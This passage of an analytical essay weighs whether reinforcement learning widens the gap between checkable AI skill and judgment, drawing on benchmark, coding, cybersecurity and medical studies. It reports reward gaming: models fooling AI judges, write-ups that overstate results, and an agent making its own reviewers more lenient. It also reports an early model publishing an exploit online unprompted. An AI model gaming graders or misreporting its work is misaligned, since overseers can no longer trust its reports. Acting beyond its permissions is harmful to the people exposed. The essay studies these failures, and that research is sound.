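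The two accounts are compatible, since training on near copies of the tests is a clear example of what Lindsey describes. But by the time Lindsey wrote, Anthropic had already used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Teaching reasons evidently works better than teaching examples alone but still leaves a lot of behavior unchanged. However, Lindsey gives a general assessment rather than a measurement, and doesn't separate the effects of individual methods.

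### Cost, bias and gaming

The four methods have different weaknesses, so a developer could use one to check another.

| Method | Main cost | Main bias | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Writing the criteria, then at least one grading call per answer | Toward whatever the author thought to list | Add material that seems to match the criteria |
| Simulated hindsight | Simulating a decision and its result for every answer | The simulator's mistakes about the world | Recommend whatever the simulator wrongly shows succeeding |
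| Delayed review | Months of waiting and a reviewer's time | Missing reports, and credit for luck | Give safe advice and vague predictions |
| Training on reasons | Writing and revising the examples | The values and knowledge of whoever writes them | Learn to explain good decisions without making them |

Mahmoud and colleagues note that their strong grader costs much more to run than the weak one, which is partly why developers still use weak graders. But a weak grader may not save money if the model spends half the training run learning to fool it.

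The most important difference between graders is whether they have information that the model lacked when it answered. A grader might have a reference answer, the results of running a program, or six months of sales figures. It can then be a weaker model than the one it grades, since it takes little intelligence to see that sales were half of a memo's forecast. Even modest extra information helps. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models trained with rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without them.

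A grader with no extra information can help only to the extent that faults are easier to notice than to avoid. That is often true of simple work. Greenblatt at Redwood Research found that AI reviewers gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward projects when he told them not to trust the existing write-ups. On other projects, write-ups convinced reviewers that an AI had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that kind of cheating. When the AI doing the work also launched its own reviewers, its instructions sometimes made their reviews more lenient.

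A smarter grader doesn't necessarily solve this. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit ordinary AI judges of every size. Judges that reasoned before scoring were harder to exploit directly, but the models trained with them learned to produce answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to check the results. One such model won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing test, so a developer who relied on that judge would have concluded that the model was an excellent writer.

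Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly approves 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three will approve the same bad answer only 0.1% of the time. If half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot that all three share, that rate rises to about 5%, and adding a fourth judge with the same blind spot will barely lower it. Mahmoud and colleagues chose judges from three companies to reduce this risk, and each judge agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The researchers still couldn't rule out errors that these judges shared with the training graders.

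Graders are especially likely to share blind spots when the task is to foresee consequences, because the facts that matter are often missing from everything the graders can read. Three excellent models could review the migration plan and all miss the mailing job, because the plan doesn't mention it. A much weaker model with access to the company's list of scheduled jobs could find it in a minute.

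## How current models compare on checkable work and on judgment

The most direct comparisons score the same software twice, first with automatic tests and then by asking a person whether it is good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has published two such studies, and the automatic score was much higher in both.

### The same code, tested and then reviewed

In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed all of the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions and judged that all of them needed more work before a maintainer could accept them.

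| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The sample of passing submissions is tiny, at four, but they had most of the same faults as the failing ones. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task took a maintainer. METR had expected this kind of gap because RLVR relies on automatic scores. Still, leaving out documentation is a fairly shallow failure, and a user can often fix it by asking the model for it again.

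The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

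METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and the maintainers approve 24 of its changes, its adjusted approval rate is 24/0.68, or 35%. That is 25 points below its test score. In METR's results, the gap averaged 24 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

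Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some didn't really solve the problem, and others solved it but broke other code. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on a similar number of the 95 problems (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

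Automatic tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject another fix that works equally well. METR looked for this error in 27 problems and found it in only one, so in its sample the tests were mostly too lenient.

### Months of work, if the model can check it

METR usually measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the best public models have a time horizon somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need new ideas.

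That is about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks, but Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4. He thought the horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies was a half to a third as long as on METR's. Together, these figures imply that a model could handle easily checked tasks 40 to 60 times as long as typical internal ones. These are rough estimates based on Greenblatt's own experiments and other people's demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The horizon would be much shorter for a 90% success rate.

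When a task is easy to verify, the developer can train the model on similar tasks, and the model can check its own work while doing the job. It can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat.

The second effect can be very large. Suppose a project has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without any checking, the chance of finishing with no errors is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Now suppose a test catches 95% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the model repeats each step until the test passes. The chance that an accepted step is wrong falls to

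$$\frac{0.1\times0.05}{0.9+0.1\times0.05}\approx0.0055$$

and the chance of finishing with no errors rises to about 76%. The model is no better at any single step than before.

Greenblatt suspects that this effect matters more than the training. He compares three groups of tasks: those the model can check itself, those that only the developer can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to drop much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. If he's right, much of the gap between skill and judgment exists because models have no verifier while they work. An agent with a realistic copy of the company's systems would then make better decisions about migrations, even without training on migrations.

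A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post offered another possible explanation, that these enormous tasks are also easy to split into small pieces for many workers who each know little about the whole. If that is the reason, models would do less well on a long task that one worker has to understand as a whole, even if it was easy to check.

Greenblatt's experiments suggest that judgment can limit a model even when the goal is checkable. He had agents attempt two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of guidance from him, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and they sometimes chose the wrong priorities. He also gave them an AI research problem that was easy to verify. There they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas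 and deciding which ones to pursue. (The starting point was already well optimized, which made progress harder for anyone.)

He says the models' "taste" and "judgment" are quite bad in many domains, especially those that are harder to train with reinforcement learning. Human observers who barely knew a project could often see mistakes the agents had missed. This is one experienced user's impression, but it agrees with METR's reviews.

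### Looking for the cause in task data

A later analysis of METR's benchmark mostly did not find that models do better on tasks that are easier to check. If easy checking explains where models do well, that pattern should appear across a large collection of tasks.

The analyst had GPT-5.4 explore each task and rate it on about 25 properties, most of them yes-or-no questions. One was whether an agent could cheaply check its own score, and another was whether the task resembled common training tasks. For each task and model, the analyst then calculated

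$$r=s-\hat s$$

where $s$ is the model's actual success rate and $\hat s$ is the rate its time horizon would predict for a task of that length. A positive $r$ means that the model did better than expected. If cheap checking helped, tasks that allowed it should have had a higher average $r$ across the four models in the analysis.

The effects were small and uncertain. One of the three properties the analyst had named in advance as most promising had the opposite effect to the one expected. In the wider set, only one property, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant.

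The analyst still thinks that models are much stronger at some tasks than others, and blames the null result mostly on the data and method. Every task in the collection has an automatic score, so the analysis had no hard-to-check tasks to compare. Still, the result weakens the case for any simple explanation. There is good evidence that models' abilities are uneven, but much less that checkability is the cause.

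### Exploit writing

Exploits are easy to check and can do a lot of damage. The best-documented jump in the ability to write them came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Two other evaluations support the finding. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues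 at Anthropic called the improvement a step-change.

It's less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to organizations that used the model to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

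Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantages in security work are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at ranking flaws by severity. False alarms are fewer partly because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to confirm that a flaw is real. The model can therefore use a checkable skill to verify its work on a harder task.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its ability to write exploits came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, "narrow" is a misleading word for what this kind of training produces, because the gains carried over to a dangerous skill the model had not practiced. It would also mean that a developer can't keep a model from becoming good at attacks just by leaving them out of its training. But exploit writing is close to programming and has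 an equally clear test of success, so this is little evidence about whether the gains transfer to judgment.

A model can know how to write an exploit without knowing what to do with it. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that an early version of Mythos published an exploit online without being asked. For the public version of the next model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic left part of the decision to separate classifiers, which detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. With the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to keep blocking some harmless requests to get a wider safety margin. These choices require weighing harm against usefulness, and a higher exploit score wouldn't help anyone do that.

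### Diagnosis under uncertainty

Medicine provides the strongest evidence against a large gap. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together on a diagnosis and debate the possibilities.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case in steps, asking questions, ordering tests and revising its opinion as results arrive, much as a doctor would. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

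The benchmark also tracks the estimated cost of the tests, which penalizes a system for ordering everything. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that OpenAI's o3 on its own was right 78.6% of the time at an estimated cost of $7,850, while MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time at $2,397. MAI-DxO was better at deciding what was worth finding out, which is part of judgment.

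So AI systems can make good decisions under uncertainty, at least when the cases have known answers, as these did. The accuracy score also counts all errors equally, although missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a sprain.

EconoTimes notes that the study did not measure the quality of treatment or patient outcomes. A doctor deciding whether a frail 88-year-old should have a painful, risky test has to consider what the patient wants and whether the result would change anything, and can't learn either from a correct diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, but it may not measure how well the system handles such decisions either, because it will compare the system's assessments with physicians'.

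IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the study compared the system with individual generalists, whereas hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Specialists would presumably have scored above 36%, though this objection applies less to the emergency cases.

IT之家 also reports that most of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. As in forecasting, better general models made better decisions in a field far from programming, although pretraining on medical texts could explain much of the gain.

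### Ordinary work without a benchmark

Most office work has no answer key. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer tried in February to get agents to do three parts of the writer's job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

Claude Code rebuilt a web page for exploring an economic model, and the page worked but showed badly wrong predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that the human writer would rather have started again. One paragraph of the article gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. An automatic check for missing graphs would be easy to write, but one for unsupported explanations would be much harder.

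The agents did worst at copying a finished article from one website to another. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. This task needs little judgment, and a person can check the result in minutes, but the agents had trouble operating the websites. Models can therefore fail for reasons other than poor judgment, and a task that looks trivial to people may still be hard for a model that has had little practice at it.

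This was an informal trial by one person, and the agents are now almost a year old. But the trial included problems that a benchmark of clean, self-contained tasks would leave out. Like Wei, Epoch AI thinks benchmarks favor such tasks because they are easy to score automatically. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an expensive benchmark of realistic job tasks, but AI's effect on the economy remained small.

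### Why a missing score proves little

Judgment is hard to train and to test because both require someone to say which decisions were good. Developers have measured some side effects, such as the rates of destructive actions described earlier, but advice on a five-year business strategy would take five years to test.

Using expert reviewers avoids the wait but adds noise. Let $q$ be the share of a model's work that is good, $t$ the chance that a reviewer approves good work, and $f$ the chance that the reviewer approves bad work. The approval rate is then

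$$a=f+(t-f)q$$

With a perfect reviewer, the approval rate $a$ equals $q$, the share of work that is good. METR's maintainers approved 68% of human changes that their projects had previously accepted, so we use $t=0.68$ as the approval rate for good work and assume $f=0.20$ for bad work. If one model does good work 50% of the time and another 60%, their approval rates will be 44% and 48.8%, so a 10-point difference in good work becomes a 4.8-point difference in approval.

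A perfect test would need about 385 pieces of work from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The reviewers would need about 1,700 from each. At half an hour per review, comparing two models once would take about 1,700 hours of expert time, while a computer could run automatic tests on all 3,400 pieces overnight.

A lack of scores for judgment is therefore not evidence that models lack judgment. If nobody had written thousands of precise forecasting questions and waited for the answers, people could easily still assume that machines forecast far worse than the best humans. Similarly, a company can't tell from a model's coding scores, however high, whether the model will think of the mailing job before a migration.

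Human judgment is often measured just as poorly. The physicians in Microsoft's study missed more than half of the emergency diagnoses, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes they saw, though their projects had once accepted all of them. A model's judgment could be far from ideal and still better than that of the people it advises. To find out whether it is, a company would have to score its engineers' decisions about migrations as carefully as it scored the agent's.

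## Whether further training must widen the gap

Even a perfect measurement of today's gap between skill and judgment would not show whether the gap is growing. Judgment may lag only because developers started working on it later, in which case it could catch up. But if the training method itself causes the lag, each round of training should add more to skill than to judgment.

### When the gap grows

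Suppose a round of training raises skill by $a$ points. A share $\tau$ of that gain transfers to judgment, and training aimed directly at judgment adds another $b$ points. The gap then changes by

$$a-(\tau a+b)=(1-\tau)a-b$$

so it widens only if $b<(1-\tau)a$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 10 and $\tau$ is 0.6. Six points transfer to judgment, so training on judgment itself must add four to keep the gap constant. If $b$ is 2, the gap grows by 2 points, and if $b$ is 5, it shrinks by 1. So partial transfer alone does not necessarily widen the gap. Transfer can also be negative, as when Gemma's common sense about time got worse after mathematics training. If $\tau$ were −0.1, training on judgment would have to add 11 points to keep the gap from growing.

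The change in the gap is harder to measure than the formula makes it look, because skill and judgment have no common scale. A model might pass 90% of its coding tasks and make good decisions 50% of the time, then reach 95% and 58% a year later. The gap in percentage points falls from 40 to 37. But the model has halved its coding failures while making only 16% fewer bad decisions, so the gap widens if it is measured as the ratio of the two failure rates.

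One way around this is to compare both abilities with people's and measure the gap in years. If AI matched professional programmers in 2026 and experienced managers in 2029, its judgment would be three years behind its programming. Researchers could then check whether the lag was longer or shorter for matching the best people in each field. They would still need a reliable way to rank managers by judgment, which is also hard.

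### Improvement without contact with the world

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems will not surpass people at everything else soon after they automate AI research, though many people expect them to. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practice. Companies have plenty of text about most kinds of work but no record of the work itself. Code is an exception, because the text is the product. Training a model on text about other kinds of work is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help with this work, because there are no examples of it to learn from.

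Reed argues that simulation wouldn't help much either. An AI system can't tell whether it has simulated a task correctly if it doesn't yet understand the task. Some of the necessary facts also don't exist yet, since nobody knows what millions of customers will prefer until a product reaches them. An AI improving itself in a data center would therefore raise its test scores without getting much better at what the tests are meant to measure.

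Reed writes about ability in general, but many of his examples call for judgment, such as choosing which drone design would help Ukraine most. An isolated developer of this kind would have a large $a$, a small $\tau$ and a $b$ close to zero, and the gap would widen every round.

The weakest step is the assumption that $\tau$ is small. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that gains from reinforcement learning spread. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's exploit writing to general training in coding and reasoning, and forecasting has improved along with general models. Reed also notes that Claude writes persuasively about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. This example weakens his case, because a computer can simulate Dominion exactly and determine the winner, so a developer could supply the missing practice at any time.

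Reed also doesn't expect the shortage to last forever. He thinks AI companies will get the signal they need by deploying models throughout the economy, though this will be slow and expensive. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the related argument that jobs require judgment and local knowledge a hundred times a day, while AI companies build in skills one at a time. His remedy is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, but he thinks reaching the human level may take another five to ten years.

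One reader replied that a large group of AI agents could learn a job faster than a person would, even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The group could notice which skill it lacked, put the equivalent of thousands of engineers' labor into building practice environments for that skill, and train in them. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies of an agent into a thousand different wars.

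### AI systems that build their own practice

That reply depends on what kind of training environments AI systems can build. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions to a task as equivalent to the ability to create a reinforcement learning environment for it. If that is right, the easiest environments for AI systems to build will be for tasks whose solutions can already be checked.

The published systems mostly fit this pattern. *PhoneWorld* (2026) describes a generator of practice tasks for agents that use phone apps. The generator identifies which data in an app can change, uses this to determine which outcomes a program can verify, and writes its tasks accordingly, so the selection happens before any training starts. Such a generator could produce a task to move a dentist's appointment to Friday, because the calendar's database would show the change, but it could not score an agent's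 decision about which of the week's appointments to cancel.

Production of training environments is growing quickly. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes both the problem generator and the verifier, and using more environments improved reasoning substantially even with the same total number of problems. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 synthetic environments and mentions that DeepSeek had already generated thousands. *SPADE* (2026) jointly trains the model that designs the environments and the agent that practices in them, so the tasks keep pace with the agent's ability.

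The quality of training environments is a problem. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, AI-written web environments. Agents training there often failed because the environment was broken, and they learned better once the developers had verified it. An environment can also work perfectly without resembling the real world. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that methods for checking correctness are well established, but the study of how closely environments match the real world is not.

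This matters more for foresight than for skill. An agent can practice writing migrations on a working database, but to practice foreseeing their effects it needs a company with the clutter that real companies accumulate. An AI-written company will contain a mailing job, for example, only if the AI came up with one.

None of this proves that AI builders favor checkable tasks in training more than human builders did, since people needed automatic scores too. The clearer effect is that AI greatly reduces the work of creating checkable practice, while a six-month outcome still takes six months. So $a$ probably rises more than $b$.

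Other evidence suggests that further training need not widen the gap. *Golden Goose* (2026) turns ordinary text into checkable tasks by hiding a passage and asking the model to pick it out from several candidates. The method produced over 700,000 tasks from sources that developers usually leave out of RLVR, such as science textbooks. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on cybersecurity tasks made from raw web pages outperformed a specialized 7-billion-parameter model. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) pursues the same aim in other fields that rely heavily on expert knowledge.

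A developer could apply this to accident reports by hiding the part about what broke. That would be an easy way to train consequence evaluation on real events. But the list of candidates would have to include the mailing job, and recognizing it there is much easier than thinking of it.

### Faster pretraining

Pretraining has also been improving, and because it covers everything people write about, it might raise judgment along with skill.

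Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the average runs over $N$ tokens of text the model hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In nats, the usual unit, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

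*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The change of pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary research arrived at once, along with computing power the company had not yet used. That would make the jump a one-time catch-up. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

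The improvement can reach judgment only if several things are true. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so one condition is that the models also improved on other text. They probably did, because Ivanov measured open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and those that did well on one did well on the others.

Lower loss must also translate into more capable models, and the evidence that it does is mixed. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on December 5 that OpenAI's loss has broken its earlier trend while two broad indexes of capability have not. The sevenfold acceleration in loss reduction has therefore not brought an equal acceleration in capability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they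 use additional output.

Only indirect evidence supports the last link, from general capability to judgment. For example, stronger general models produced better diagnoses in Microsoft's study.

Even if all the links hold, better pretraining narrows the gap only if it adds more to judgment than to skill, and it might add more to skill. Pachocki argues that other training methods mostly harness intelligence from pretraining. A model that starts out stronger will sometimes succeed at harder tasks, and RLVR can reinforce those successes, so better pretraining may raise $a$ as well.

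Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. If pretraining broadens ability and reinforcement learning sharpens it, models from those years should be especially uneven, and those from late 2026 less so. Researchers could test this on existing models.

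Rules could also shift progress toward reinforcement learning. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to the pretraining loss, and to cross them only after reaching milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would push companies to get more out of that stage. Ivanov estimates that among open models with the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier. A limit on pretraining might therefore roughly halve the pace of progress, and the remaining progress would come disproportionately from reinforcement learning.

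### Saturated scores and hidden progress

Skill may also reach a limit. *Golden Goose* reports that gains increasingly level off when developers keep training on a limited supply of checkable problems. If $a$ fell from 10 to 4 in the earlier example, $b = 2$ would be enough to narrow the gap slightly.

A model can keep improving at a skill after its test scores level off. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker observes that FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that researchers had designed to last, was approaching saturation within a year or two. A model that scores 98% can gain at most two more points, however much better it becomes. Judgment would then appear to be catching up in a comparison of scores, even if the model had moved on from exam problems to unsolved ones.

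Software skill shows little sign of leveling off. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) extrapolated that in three years AI would complete half of the easily verified, self-contained tasks that take professionals a month. By April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the best public models were already at a month or more on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas.

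Judgment could be improving without anyone noticing. In the twelve-model experiment mentioned earlier, each model made three attempts to reproduce a 2018 AI safety study, in which a small neural network identifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The experimenter listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

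The counts rose from GPT-3.5 onward, but almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5. GPT-4 built neither the network nor the debate correctly. GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholders for the hardest parts. Programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

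A pass/fail score hides this kind of progress because a model must meet all 14 requirements to pass. If it meets each one with probability $r$, independently, it passes with probability $r^{14}$. Raising $r$ from 50% to 80% increases the chance of passing only from almost zero to 4%. Raising $r$ from 80% to 95% increases it to 49%.

The experiment shows that whether an agent still misses the mailing job is a poor measure of progress, but it doesn't show that judgment has been improving, because the task was mostly coding. A finer measure would record whether the agent looked for other programs that use the column, chose a quiet hour for the lock, and asked the database's owner. If today's agents do these things more often than last year's, their foresight is improving even if they still break the mailing job.

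### The method and the budget

Developers decide how much effort to put into judgment, and the growth condition can take this into account. Let $A$ be the gain in skill if a developer spends a whole round on skill, $B$ the gain in judgment if it spends the whole round on judgment, and $x$ the share of effort that goes to judgment. If gains are proportional to effort, the gap widens when

$$Bx<(1-\tau)A(1-x)$$

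With illustrative values of $A=10$, $B=2$ and $\tau=0.6$, the developer has to devote more than two thirds of its effort to judgment to narrow the gap. If better graders raised $B$ to 8, more than one third would be enough.

The method largely determines $A$, $B$ and $\tau$. It makes $A$ large because scores are quick and accurate. It makes $B$ small because outcomes arrive late and alternatives go unseen, which leaves a model little to learn from. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning gives depth without breadth, $\tau$ is low too. But the method doesn't determine $x$. With a low $B$, the gap will widen whenever developers train on the signal that is easiest to get, though they can choose not to.

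Reed observes that the industry has converged on coding and AI research. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML as it did on the other indexes, and Epoch AI thinks recent training may have neglected WeirdML's unusual setup. This suggests that gains go where developers direct them. Gains from pretraining may also depend on developers' choices. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Developers choose the data, so they could include more records of decisions and their outcomes.

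AI companies could also pay for slower checks. Redwood Research calculated that a billion dollars, a plausible budget for a large AI company, would buy 10 million training environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000. For $10,000, a company could hire experts at $100 an hour for about a hundred hours, enough for several people to examine a difficult business decision closely.

Spending more can't make next year's outcomes available sooner or settle disagreements about values, so $B$ stays low for decisions that depend on them. Another training method wouldn't make the outcomes available sooner either.

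### Predictions through 2028

The two views have different implications for the next two years.

| What to measure | If the gap widens | If it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject | The 24-point difference METR found persists on harder projects | The difference shrinks, even without training on maintainers' verdicts |
| Predicting what an action will cause | Stays well behind ordinary forecasting | Catches up with ordinary forecasting |
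| Finding hidden dependencies in an unfamiliar system | Improves mainly after training on similar systems | Improves with each stronger general model |
| Where better judgment appears first | In industries whose companies share their data | In many fields at about the same time |

The last row in the middle column comes from Reed, who thinks AI companies may have to take over industries one by one to get the feedback they need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is far more optimistic about the pace of AI but has a similar doubt. In an interview quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, he expected AI to handle coding end to end within one or two years. He said his remaining uncertainty, even over long periods, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

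The usual graphs of AI progress won't show whether further training must widen the gap between narrow skills and judgment. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the trends experts extrapolate rely heavily on things that are easy to measure. A test of foresight would have to include problems the developers hadn't prepared for and give partial credit.

The argument that better pretraining closes the gap may be the first to be tested. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the pace since February and more than three years at the earlier pace. If models in that range are much better at mathematics but no better at predicting what a migration will break, the argument will be hard to defend.
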